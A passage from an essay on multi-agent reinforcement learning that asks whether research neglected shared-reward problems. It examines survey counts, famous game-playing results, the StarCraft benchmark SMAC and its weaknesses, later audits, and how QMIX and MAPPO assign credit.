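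More recently, *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) divided the field into three categories. Two include cooperation (centrally coordinated cooperation, and ad hoc interaction and cooperation), and the third covers settings with noncooperative incentives. These divisions don't show how large each category is, because a survey can give equal space to subjects with very different numbers of papers. But researchers probably wouldn't have kept a standard category for common interest from 2008 to 2025 if few people worked on it.

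These schemes are hard to compare because they use the word "mixed" differently. The 2019 survey uses it both for general-sum games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and for contests between two teams. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) uses it only for settings where agents form rival groups, as in a soccer match. That scheme has no category for the prisoner's dilemma, whose two players neither share a goal nor have strictly opposed ones.

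A single survey can also put the same work in two categories. Du and colleagues cite a 2018 work by OpenAI, the company behind the Dota 2 system, as an example of both zero-sum play and the mixed setting.

### The missing count

No one appears to have published a count of multi-agent papers by type of game, even in reviews from 2025 and 2026. The program's own citation analysis came close to one, but its published figures cover only games of conflicting interest.

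Totals from recent reviews can't reliably show how much of the field studied shared rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) draws on 84 reports, of which 40 are core studies and the rest provide background. The reviewers found the core studies through expert knowledge, databases and chains of citations, and accepted work in either cooperative or competitive games. Tallying the 40 by type would show only what these reviewers chose from one area of application. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers 29 papers, which the reviewers also found through an iterative search. Tallying those would probably overstate the share of common-interest research, since agents with a shared goal have the most to gain from communicating. Gorsane and colleagues examined a larger sample of 75 papers but included only cooperative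 work, so it can't show what share of the field was cooperative.

A proper count wouldn't be very difficult. One could draw 200 multi-agent learning papers at random from the main machine-learning conferences between, say, 2015 and 2020, and classify each by the rewards its agents received in the experiments. Classifying papers this way would also avoid the problems of a keyword search. Contests between two teams and papers that test a method on several types of game would each need their own category. If 40% of the sample used a shared reward, the true share would probably be within about seven percentage points of that.

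Even this count would leave part of the dispute open. It would address the complaint that the field published few papers on common interest, but the complaint that the field spent too much of its effort on conflict depends on the share of research that used shared rewards. That share can fall while the number of shared-reward papers grows, if research on other games grows faster.

### Papers and importance

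"Neglected" could mean that a subject has few papers, too few for its importance, few famous results, or little technical progress. A subject can be neglected in one sense but not another, since thousands of papers might produce no famous results or no technical progress.

The number of papers contradicts the claim that researchers neglected common-interest problems. The literature on cooperation was already large in 2005, and by 2020 researchers had added a new generation of methods and benchmarks. Conflict may have received an even larger share of the research, but a smaller share of a growing field doesn't necessarily mean that common-interest problems were neglected.

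Importance is harder to judge, because it depends on how much research a subject deserves. A thousand papers may be far too few on a problem that could cause a disaster. Defending the 2020 claim in this way would mean arguing that common-interest problems matter so much that two decades of work fell short. But Dafoe and colleagues argued most strongly about problems with several principals, which points to a shortage of research on mixed motives more than on common interest.

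A claim that one type of game gets too little attention for its importance needs a good deal of argument, because even researchers with similar concerns can disagree about the importance of whole research areas. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), the AI-safety researcher Andrew Critch scored ten areas by how much they might help to prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 and gave 7 to computational social choice, the study of algorithms for collective decisions such as voting. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, replied in the comments that he would have ordered the areas differently, though he added that he had not yet thought deeply about it.

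### Results in *Nature* and *Science*

The case for neglect is much stronger if it concerns famous results. *Nature* and *Science* are the two general science journals in which a result is most likely to reach people outside the field. Between 2015 and 2020, their best-known papers on game-playing AI with more than one player were these:

| Year | Result | Journal | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
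| 2015 | Cepheus, two-player limit poker | *Science* | Two-player zero-sum |
| 2016 | AlphaGo, Go | *Nature* | Two-player zero-sum |
| 2017 | DeepStack, two-player no-limit poker | *Science* | Two-player zero-sum |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, Go | *Nature* | Two-player zero-sum |
| 2018 | Libratus, two-player no-limit poker | *Science* | Two-player zero-sum |
| 2018 | AlphaZero, chess, shogi and Go | *Science* | Two-player zero-sum |
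| 2019 | Capture the Flag agents | *Science* | Zero-sum between two teams |
| 2019 | Pluribus, six-player poker | *Science* | Zero-sum with six players |
| 2019 | AlphaStar, StarCraft II | *Nature* | Two-player zero-sum |

Seven of the nine are two-player zero-sum games. AlphaStar is among them because it played the full game one against one, unlike the teams in the StarCraft benchmark. In six-player poker, two players could gain by working together against the others, but the rules forbid it. Capture the Flag is the only entry in which cooperation was part of the task, and its teams still competed against each other. None of the nine games gives every player the same reward.

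The list might miss a less famous paper, but one or two additions would not change the pattern. In 2014, *Science* featured a swarm of about a thousand small robots that cooperated to arrange themselves into shapes. The robots followed rules that engineers had written, so the result belongs more to robotics than to multi-agent learning.

The pattern reflects what journals choose to publish as well as what researchers choose to study. Any reader can understand what it means for a program to beat a world champion at Go. Most shared-reward tasks have no comparable champion, and a team that raises the best score on a benchmark from 80% to 90% is unlikely to make the news. Research on mixed motives had no similar success until 2022, when *Science* published a paper on Cicero, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and can break them.

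### Progress and Critch's scores

The evidence from technical progress is less clear. Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2002 that researchers should not expect an efficient method that always finds the best joint policy. But a team can perform well without the best policy, and researchers clearly made progress on that. In 2006 Shoham and colleagues said that most of the literature on multi-agent learning dealt with two agents repeatedly playing one small game. By 2019 researchers were training teams of video-game units that each saw only part of a battlefield. A high score in those battles doesn't establish how much coordination they required.

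Critch's 2020 post also scored each area for neglect, which he defined as technical progress relative to the amount he thought necessary, not as a lack of "buzz". He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 4 for 2020, and forecast 0 for 2030. He wrote that the area had been somewhat neglected five years earlier but had "picked up a lot", and he expected it to keep growing, partly because agents that learn alongside others keep setting each other new challenges.

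Five of the ten areas had a higher neglect score for 2020 than multi-agent reinforcement learning, including interpretability (making AI systems' reasoning understandable to people), at 6, and accountability in machine learning, at 7. Only one other area, preference learning, had a forecast neglect score of 0 for 2030. Critch published his scores about a month before Dafoe and colleagues released their paper, so he was judging the same field at nearly the same time, and he plainly did not regard it as badly neglected.

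Critch's scores are weak evidence about common-interest problems. He calls them "entirely subjective" and says he made almost no attempt to defer to other researchers' views. Because neglect depends on how much progress he thought necessary, his low neglect score may partly reflect how little he expected the area to help. He also scored multi-agent reinforcement learning as a whole, so common-interest problems could have been neglected even if the field overall was not. He did have shared-reward research in mind, since at least five of the 14 papers he recommends concern teams with a common goal, on topics such as robot soccer with unfamiliar teammates and learned communication.

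Critch's preferences within the area are more informative than the total. He was most interested in agents that train separately, can communicate and have separate, imperfectly aligned objectives. He calls such objectives "competitive", which is close to mixed motives, and calls zero-sum tasks "adversarial". He thought this set-up best represented how AI systems from different human institutions would interact. He feared that most other multi-agent research would mainly help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Even the research he preferred worried him somewhat, because machines that become very good at cooperating with one another might leave people out.

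## What the StarCraft benchmark and its rivals test

A team can do well on a cooperative task without cooperating much. If a team could win a battle by having each unit attack the nearest enemy, a high win rate would show only that the units had learned to attack. So it matters what teams in the shared-reward literature had to do to succeed. In about half of the papers in one large sample, they had to win small battles in StarCraft II.

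### Fourteen small battles

Before 2019, most multi-agent reinforcement learning researchers tested their methods on toy problems of their own design, which made it hard to compare papers. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) offered a common test, usually called SMAC, in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*. They gave two reasons for choosing cooperative problems. Many practical systems have a single user who can state the overall goal, such as less traffic. Cooperative problems are also easier to evaluate than general-sum games, where a method's score depends on which opponents it faces. Baumann also used ease of scoring to explain the popularity of zero-sum games.

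In the full game of StarCraft II, a player gathers resources, builds an army and controls all of its units. SMAC keeps only the fighting and gives each unit its own agent. An agent observes the units within a distance of nine and can attack enemies within six. For each unit in sight, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type. A teammate out of sight looks the same as a dead one. The agent can stop, move in one of four directions or attack a particular enemy, and healers heal teammates instead of attacking.

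All agents on the team receive the same reward, which consists of the damage they do to the enemy, 10 points for each kill and 200 for victory, scaled so that the maximum total is about 20. Researchers usually report the win rate, the share of battles in which the team destroys every enemy before time runs out. SMAC allows centralised training but requires decentralised execution. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy army with hand-written rules.

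Winning can take coordination. Suppose an enemy has 10 points of health left and five units can each do 6 points of damage. Two shots will kill it, so if all five units fire at it, three shots are wasted. But each unit has to pick a target without knowing what the others will pick. On the "corridor" map, six units face 24 enemies and need to block a narrow passage to avoid being surrounded.

These were the win rates in 2019, in per cent. Under independent learning, each agent learns alone. VDN and the newer QMIX train the team's agents jointly. Under the simple rule, the whole team attacks the closest enemy until it dies, then moves on to the next.

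| Map | Team | Enemy | Independent | VDN | QMIX | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | 75 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 10 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 21 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | 34 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
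| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | 7 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same | 99 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | 49 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | 45 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
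| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 31 | 53 | 65 | 19 |

The simple rule ignores the limits on sight, yet it never won on nine of the 14 maps, so most of them require more than attacking the nearest enemy together. It won 90% of battles on 2s3z and 81% on 1c3s5z, so a high score on those two maps is weak evidence of coordination. A fourth learning method, COMA, scored slightly lower than the rule on average. SMAC was a hard test in 2019, and on three of its maps no method won more than 3% of battles.

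### Can a battle be a cooperative task?

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) calls SMAC "fully cooperative", although every task is a fight. The label is technically correct because the enemy follows a fixed script.

Suppose that in state s the script chooses enemy action e with probability ρ(e | s). The game then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, **a**, e), where **a** is the team's joint action. From the team's side, the probability of reaching s′ is

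T(s, **a**, s′) = Σₑ ρ(e | s) P(s′ | s, **a**, e).

This is an ordinary transition function, like the one for the two robots in the smoke-filled building. If the script stores information, such as which unit it is chasing, that information becomes part of the state. The resulting model has one team and one reward function. The enemy has no reward of its own, so it is part of the environment, like the smoke.

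The argument holds only while the script stays fixed, which lets the team look for the single best joint policy. If the enemy learned too, ρ would change as the team changed, and the result would be a zero-sum game between two teams, in which a tactic that had worked might stop working.

The field's main test of cooperation, SMAC, depicts a battle, but the agents on the team being trained have no conflict of interest with one another. A team fighting a forest fire would face a problem of the same mathematical form, and nobody would call that a zero-sum game. Dafoe and colleagues themselves treat each side in a two-team game as a setting of pure common interest, and SMAC is simpler than a two-team game.

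The objection is stronger as a comment on researchers' tastes. Samvelyan and colleagues motivated their work with self-driving cars, drones and network traffic, none of which need an enemy, but all 14 scenarios they built are battles. This choice also has a practical drawback, because agents can learn the scripted enemy's weaknesses. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) reports that in recorded battles on a later version of the benchmark, the built-in AI tended to chase units aggressively, which let the team lure it out of position. Part of a high win rate may therefore come from exploiting one predictable opponent. *MARPO* (2025), which introduces a new training method, attributes overfitting on SMAC to the limited variety of opponents and adds a variant called SMAC-Hard to its tests. A predictable enemy makes SMAC a weaker test of teamwork, but the teammates still have identical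 interests.

### How much rested on SMAC

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, recorded how researchers tested their methods in 75 papers published between 2016 and early 2022. SMAC appeared in 37 of them. The Multi-Particle Environments, a set of simple tasks in which agents move around a flat plane, appeared in 33, and the next most common environment appeared in nine. Almost half of the papers used only one environment, and 13 used SMAC alone.

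The highest win rates published in 2021 were at or near 100% on most of the 14 most popular maps, and between 80 and 90% on the rest. Taking the highest figure from any paper favours long training and lucky runs. Even so, a benchmark can no longer show which of the leading methods is better when they almost always win.

The lower scores weren't reliable either. Different papers reported very different win rates for QMIX on the same map, and Gorsane and colleagues could attribute only part of the gap to differences in game version and training length. About a third of the papers didn't report how much results varied between runs. Researchers also had no fixed list of maps. The 37 SMAC papers used 39 maps between them, and half of those appeared in only one or two papers.

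Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from 2019 to show how the choice of maps can affect results. With all 14 maps included, QMIX clearly beat VDN. They then kept only six maps, two from each level of difficulty, a typical number and mix for a published paper. On those six, QMIX's advantage disappeared and VDN learned faster.

The win rates in the table above show why. Most of QMIX's lead over VDN comes from three maps: 2c_vs_64zg, 27m_vs_30m and MMM2. None of them is among the six (corridor, bane_vs_bane, 2s_vs_1sc, 5m_vs_6m, 3s_vs_5z and 6h_vs_8z). On those six, QMIX averages 58% and VDN 59%, compared with 65% and 53% on the full set. Gorsane and colleagues don't accuse anyone of choosing maps to favor a method, but no rule would have prevented it.

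### Winning without looking

Near-perfect scores could mean that the methods had taught agents to coordinate very well or that the maps required little coordination. Ellis and colleagues tested the second possibility with "open-loop" agents, which observed only the time step and their own identity. Such an agent can learn that unit 3 should attack enemy 2 at step 12, but it can't respond to a wounded teammate or to an enemy that has moved.

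This can work if a battle always starts the same way and the same actions always have the same effects, because a fixed sequence of moves can then be as good as any policy.

Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop agents with MAPPO, one of the strongest methods on SMAC. Where these didn't fully solve a map, they also tried QMIX. Overall the open-loop agents did significantly worse than agents with normal observations, but the difference varied greatly from map to map. Ellis and colleagues show the win rates as curves and describe them as follows:

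| Map | Result for open-loop agents |
|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | No distinguishable difference from agents with normal observations (MAPPO) |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | High win rates, but far below those of agents with normal observations (MAPPO) |
| MMM2 | Good performance (QMIX) |
| 2c_vs_64zg | Good performance with QMIX, no learning with MAPPO |
| 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor | No good policy with either method |

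QMIX learns to estimate the total reward that a team can expect from its current situation and joint action. In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues trained another network to reproduce those estimates with all information about the units blanked out, so that it had little to go on except the time step. On every map they tested except 5m_vs_6m, the average error was below 12% of the average estimate, which suggests that the time step was enough to reproduce most of what QMIX had learned about how a battle would go.

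The open-loop agents still had some information about their enemies. The game gives each agent a list of its available actions, and an attack is on the list only when its target is in range, so the list shows which enemies are close. Ellis and colleagues kept the list in this experiment but removed it from a later one because agents could use it to infer which enemies they could attack. Some of the open-loop agents' success may come from that list.

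A team that follows a memorised plan can still be coordinated, because the training algorithm has to find moves that work well together, using a reward that doesn't show which agent earned it. But a plan that depends only on the time doesn't require any agent to act on private information, so the many SMAC maps where such a plan works hardly tested the main difficulty of a Dec-POMDP.

### The redesign

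SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' new version of the benchmark, gives each battle a random mix of three unit types and random starting positions, with the units either facing the enemy across the map or surrounded by it. An agent therefore doesn't know before the battle which unit it will control or where it will start. Units also have more realistic sight and attack ranges, which differ by type.

The open-loop agents could no longer learn a good policy on any map. Blanking out the information about units raised the error in predicting QMIX's estimates by at least 12% of the average estimate on the new maps tested, compared with at most 7% on the old ones. QMIX and MAPPO reached roughly even win rates when the two armies were the same size, and very low ones when the enemy had extra units.

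But a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily require more cooperation. MAPPO's win rate on SMACv2's five-unit maps went back to nearly 100% when the random starting positions were removed. Agents without memory did worse than agents with it but still learned reasonable policies. Ellis and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty of SMACv2 is coping with many different battles, which a single agent commanding the whole army would also have to do. MAPPO, which uses the full state during training, did about as well as a version in which each agent learned only from its own observations.

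They therefore added a harder variant to test what they call "meaningful partial observability", in which one agent has information that a teammate needs and can't work out for itself. Only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to keep seeing it, and each of the others has a probability p of ever being able to see that enemy. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving several of the tasks when p = 1, which lets every agent see every enemy in range. The same methods struggled to reach even modest win rates when p = 0, where only the first agent sees the enemy, and raising p to 0.5 hardly helped. Because the battles differ only in which agents can see which enemies, the drop comes from the need to act on a teammate's private information.

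### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of check to other benchmarks. They trained agents on 37 scenarios, with ten runs for each method, and tested whether the agents benefited from memory and whether they coordinated.

To study memory, Tessera and colleagues compared recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, with feed-forward networks, which respond only to the current observation. They paired each recurrent training run with a feed-forward run that had the same scenario, algorithm and random seed. They counted memory as useful if a statistical test on the paired differences showed that the recurrent agents scored reliably higher, and if those agents' actions also depended on their history.

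The measures of dependence come from information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. Tessera and colleagues used it to ask how much you could learn about an agent's action from:

- its own history, if you already know its current observation;
- a teammate's history and current observation, if you already know the agent's own (private information);
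- a teammate's action at the same moment, if you already know what both of them observe (simultaneous coordination);
- a teammate's past, if you already know the agent's own past (coordination over time).

For example, suppose one agent knows which of several landmarks is the target, and a second agent has to go there. If the first agent's observations help predict where the second will go, even after accounting for everything the second has seen, the measure of private information is positive.

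With limited data, these measures can exceed zero even when there is no real connection. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within each episode, which destroys any real connection, and recalculated the measures. They counted a property as present if the original value exceeded the average for the shuffled data.

| Benchmark | Memory helps | Private information | Simultaneous coordination | Coordination over time |
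|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original SMAC maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
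| Total | 16 of 37 (43%) | 26 of 37 (70%) | 24 of 37 (65%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |

SMAX is a faster reimplementation of SMAC, and in MaBrax separate agents control different parts of one robot's body.

The 43% depends heavily on which scenarios are counted. Overcooked and its successor supply 16 of the 37 scenarios, and memory helped in none of those 16. In the five original Overcooked kitchens, both agents can see everything, so memory was of little use. Without those five, the figure rises to 16 of 32, or half. Memory helped on every combat map and in every particle task.

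The finding that memory didn't help these agents also doesn't establish that the task doesn't need memory. Tessera and colleagues tested only MAPPO and its independent-learning counterpart, and they acknowledge that stronger or weaker algorithms might give different results. They say that the two methods failed to make good use of memory in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. A better method might make good use of it there.

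On the three measures of teamwork, 65, 70 and 81% are probably generous estimates of how often the agents coordinated. If two agents' behaviour were unrelated, random error alone would put the measure above the shuffled average about half the time. Tessera and colleagues also took the highest value across agents and then across training methods, which makes a positive result even more likely. They did this deliberately so that any finding of no coordination would be convincing.

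At least one of the measures tracks what it is supposed to measure. Overcooked V2 added information that only one teammate can see, and private information appeared in 82% of its scenarios, compared with 20% in the fully visible original. The StarCraft redesign produced no such change, with private information appearing in two thirds of the SMAX scenarios on both the old and new maps, although three new maps are too few to support a firm conclusion. This result agrees with Ellis and colleagues' own conclusion that SMACv2 is hard mainly because its battles vary.

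### SMAX and SMAC

The audit seems to contradict the open-loop experiment. Ellis and colleagues found that agents could win on several original maps while observing almost nothing, but Tessera and colleagues found that agents benefited from memory on all nine original maps they tested.

One possible explanation is that SMAX, a reimplementation of SMAC, may differ from the original in ways that matter. In 2019 Samvelyan and colleagues compared QMIX with and without memory on two SMAC maps. Memory wasn't necessary on 3s5z, but on 3s_vs_5z it was crucial for learning to retreat while shooting. In SMAX, agents benefited from memory on both maps. The training methods also differed, so SMAX may not be the only reason for the discrepancy, but results from SMAX don't automatically transfer to SMAC.

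The two experiments also removed different information from the agents. An open-loop agent always has access to the time step, while an agent without memory may not. A recurrent network can learn to count steps, so some of the benefit of memory could come from keeping time, which is all that a team needs to follow a memorised plan. If so, even the maps where memory helped may require less reasoning about hidden information than the audit suggests.

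The particle environments were the only benchmark in which every scenario met all four criteria, though they look far simpler than StarCraft. In one task, a speaker that knows which landmark is the target but can't move has to guide a listener that can move but doesn't know the target. In another, agents have to cover different landmarks without communicating. Gorsane and colleagues found these environments in nearly as many papers as SMAC, so a good part of the literature used tasks from a family that does test teamwork. But the audit covers only three of the environments and leaves out the most popular one in the literature, in which a group of predators chases prey.

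### Conventions instead of observation

A year earlier, the same five researchers had shown how a team can succeed without observing anything. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game in which four agents each choose an action and try to predict the others' actions. The team's reward depends on how accurate the predictions are. Each agent can see what two of its neighbours did in the previous step.

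Agents with memory and normal observations scored 9.97. Blind agents, which had neither, scored 9.23. The blind agents had settled on fixed patterns of action, which made them easy for their teammates to predict. The agents with observations had mostly done the same, since their actions depended very little on what they observed.

The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed their own patterns. The remaining two agents' scores fell to 4.80 when they had sight and memory, and to 4.62 when they had neither. The agents that could see handled new partners no better, because they had never learned to watch their original partners.

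In a third experiment, Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside such programs from the start. Each program repeated a cycle of actions but began every episode at a random point in it, so no fixed plan would work. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycle and predict the next action. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. Because the same kind of network learned to observe when it had to, the researchers blame the design of benchmarks, not the learning methods.

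They found similar shortcuts in at least one popular benchmark, MaBrax, where agents given neither observations nor the current time step still moved the robot forward to some extent in several tasks. In Hanabi, by contrast, agents relied strongly on what they observed but did almost as well without memory as with it. Their observations in that experiment included the whole discard pile, so they could look up some of what a human player would have to remember.

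A convention can be a perfect solution. In the driving game, "always keep left" works without either driver observing the other. A company that always deploys its robots with the partners they trained with may not mind if they rely on conventions instead of watching one another. Those conventions become a problem when conditions change or an unfamiliar partner joins. Ordinary benchmark scores don't measure this problem, because researchers usually test a team with the same members that trained together.

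### Weak tests and the research question

Someone defending the claim that AI research skewed toward zero-sum problems could argue that these results reduce the number of papers that count as common-interest research. If the leading benchmark required little use of private information, perhaps many of the papers that used it weren't really about cooperation.

SMAC's weakness as a test doesn't change the question that researchers were trying to answer. Samvelyan and colleagues set out to study how agents with a common goal learn to coordinate when each sees only part of the battlefield, and they gave every team a shared reward. An agent that wins by choosing its actions from the timestep alone still has exactly the same interests as its teammates. The people who exposed the benchmark's flaws were also working on that question, and some of them, including Samvelyan, Foerster and Whiteson, had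 helped to create SMAC before co-writing the SMACv2 paper.

This reply is convincing if "neglected" means that few people worked on a subject, but less so if it means that there was little technical progress. Scores rose from QMIX's average of 65% in 2019 to near-perfect in 2021, but agents could win on several maps by repeating a memorised sequence of actions, so an unknown part of the improvement came from finding better sequences rather than from better teamwork. The hardest maps are better evidence of progress. On corridor, the best method won 1% of battles in 2019 and open-loop agents never learned a good policy, so later agents that won there had probably learned to respond to what they saw.

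Better benchmarks would also not address the program's other complaint, that researchers neglected mixed motives. SMACv2 is a stricter test than SMAC, but no unit in either can gain by letting its teammates down.

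## How QMIX and MAPPO use the shared reward

When an enemy dies in the StarCraft benchmark, every Marine on the team receives the same 10 points, including one that was walking the wrong way. Training that Marine on this moment alone would reinforce walking the wrong way, a difficulty known as the credit-assignment problem.

Over many battles the mistake averages out, because teams with a wandering Marine tend to earn less. But the averaging takes longer in a larger team. Suppose a Marine's own choice changes the team's reward by 1 point, while each teammate's choices independently push it up or down by about 1 point. With one teammate, the noise is as large as the effect. With 25 teammates, the noise is five times as large as the effect, and detecting the effect takes about 25 times as many battles.

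Amato describes an older remedy called difference rewards, which gives each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have earned without that agent. Calculating this requires knowing how the team would have done without the agent, which was never observed. COMA, one of the methods tested on StarCraft in 2019, estimates something similar from experience. It compares the value of the team's joint action with the average value over all the actions one agent might have taken, while holding its teammates' actions fixed. COMA addresses the credit problem very directly, yet it had the lowest average win rate of the four learning methods in that test. QMIX and MAPPO, which became much more popular, handle credit less directly.

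### QMIX: one team value built from individual ones

An action value estimates the total reward that will follow if an agent takes a given action now and acts well afterwards. A single agent can choose the action with the highest value, but for a team, the value depends on everyone's actions at once. Five units with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions to compare, and during a battle no unit sees enough to compare them.

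Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, proposed a way around this. Their method works as follows:

1. Each agent has a neural network that reads the agent's own history of observations and actions, hᵢ, and gives a number Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for each action aᵢ it could take.
2. A mixing network takes the numbers for the actions that the agents actually chose and combines them into one estimate for the team, Q_tot.
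3. Further networks read the true state of the game and set the weights of the mixing network, so an agent's number can count for more in some situations than in others.
4. The training algorithm compares Q_tot with a target, y = r + γ max Q_tot′. Here r is the team's reward, γ is the discount factor, and max Q_tot′ is the highest team value available at the next step. It then adjusts all the networks to shrink the squared error (y − Q_tot)².
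5. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network. Each one picks the action with its own highest number.

The shared reward enters in step 4 as the single number r, and no agent receives a separate reward for its own action. QMIX divides the credit by passing the error in the team's estimate back through the mixing network, changing each agent's number according to how strongly it influenced the total. Only the combination of these numbers has to match what the team earns, so an individual number doesn't predict any reward by itself.

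For step 5 to work, the agents' separate choices must add up to the best joint action. QMIX ensures this by making all the weights in the mixing network zero or positive, so that Q_tot can never fall when an individual number rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

Suppose each agent picks the action with its own highest number. Switching to any other joint action can't raise any agent's number, so it can't raise Q_tot either. The five units need to look at 50 numbers in total rather than 100,000, and none needs to know what the others have chosen. The guarantee applies only to the learned value. If Q_tot is wrong, the agents will reliably coordinate on the joint action with the highest estimated value, even if another is better.

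VDN, the older method that QMIX extends, adds the individual numbers together. A sum also never falls when one of its parts rises, but it can represent far fewer situations. Suppose two robots earn a reward of 1 if both lift an injured person and 0 otherwise. The closest sum gives 0.75 when both lift, 0.25 when only one does and −0.25 when neither does. The robots would still choose to lift, but they would undervalue the rescue and might leave it for another job worth 0.8. QMIX can represent these rewards accurately because its mixing network can learn to give a high value only when both individual numbers are high.

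### A game that misleads QMIX

QMIX cannot accurately represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. Rashid and colleagues acknowledged this limit themselves. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, demonstrated it with a small game in which two agents each choose A, B or C and both receive the payoff shown:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
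| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best outcome is for both agents to choose A. But A is the best reply only to A, and against B or C the team loses 12 points. QMIX has to rank each agent's actions in a single order, whatever the other agent does, and no single order is right here. If A ranks highest, Q_tot for A against B must be at least as high as for B against B, although the true payoffs are −12 and 0.

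Son and colleagues trained QMIX on this game for 20,000 steps. The agents acted at random throughout, so they had plenty of experience of all nine cells. QMIX learned these team values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8.08 | −8.08 | −8.08 |
| B | −8.08 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C | −8.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The true payoffs in the five cells that involve A are 8 and four times −12, which average −8. QMIX in effect averaged those five cells, so both agents avoided A and earned 0 when they could have earned 8. VDN also missed the best outcome.

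The condition on the weights doesn't strictly force this result, because it also allows a table with 8 in the A–A cell and −6 everywhere else, which would lead both agents to choose A. That table fits the payoffs slightly better, with a total squared error of 288 against about 320 for the values QMIX learned. Training probably didn't reach it because A looks bad at the start. With a partner that chooses at random, A earns −5.33 on average, while B and C earn −4. Once the agents' values for A have dropped, small adjustments may not be enough to raise them again.

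The same thing happened in a larger task, where predators on a grid had to catch prey. The team earned 1 point if at least two predators caught an animal together, but lost points if one tried alone. With four predators and the two higher penalties, the ones trained with QMIX or VDN learned to run away from the prey, even though they had identical interests and a good joint plan available.

Son and colleagues' method, QTRAN, finds the best outcome in the matrix game. It learns an unrestricted team value alongside the individual ones, and requires only that the two agree on which joint action is best. QPLEX, a later method, can also find the best outcome. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) reports a rerun of the game in which QPLEX estimated the value of that outcome at 7.98.

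How much this matters depends on the task. According to *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the payoffs in the popular StarCraft benchmarks nearly satisfy QMIX's condition, so a new method designed to escape the problem had about the same win rate as QMIX on SMACv2.

### MAPPO: the same verdict for everyone

MAPPO adapts PPO, a standard method for single agents, to teams. It trains each agent's policy directly instead of splitting the team's value into individual parts. Training makes an action more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse.

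The expectation comes from a value function, a neural network that predicts how much reward the team will earn from the current situation. After each step, the algorithm calculates an advantage. In its simplest form this is

A = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation),

where r is again the team's reward. If the value function predicted 12 more points, and the team then earned 3 and can now expect another 11, the advantage is about +2. Every agent's action at that step gets the same +2, including the action of an agent that did nothing useful. MAPPO relies on a large number of battles to average out such mistakes.

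MAPPO uses the value function only in training, so the function can take the whole team's situation as input. This makes its predictions more accurate and the advantage less noisy. For example, if the team was about to win anyway, the value function already predicts the win, so the agents get little credit for it.

The algorithm also limits how far a policy can move in one update. It calculates the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the action an agent took, and maximises

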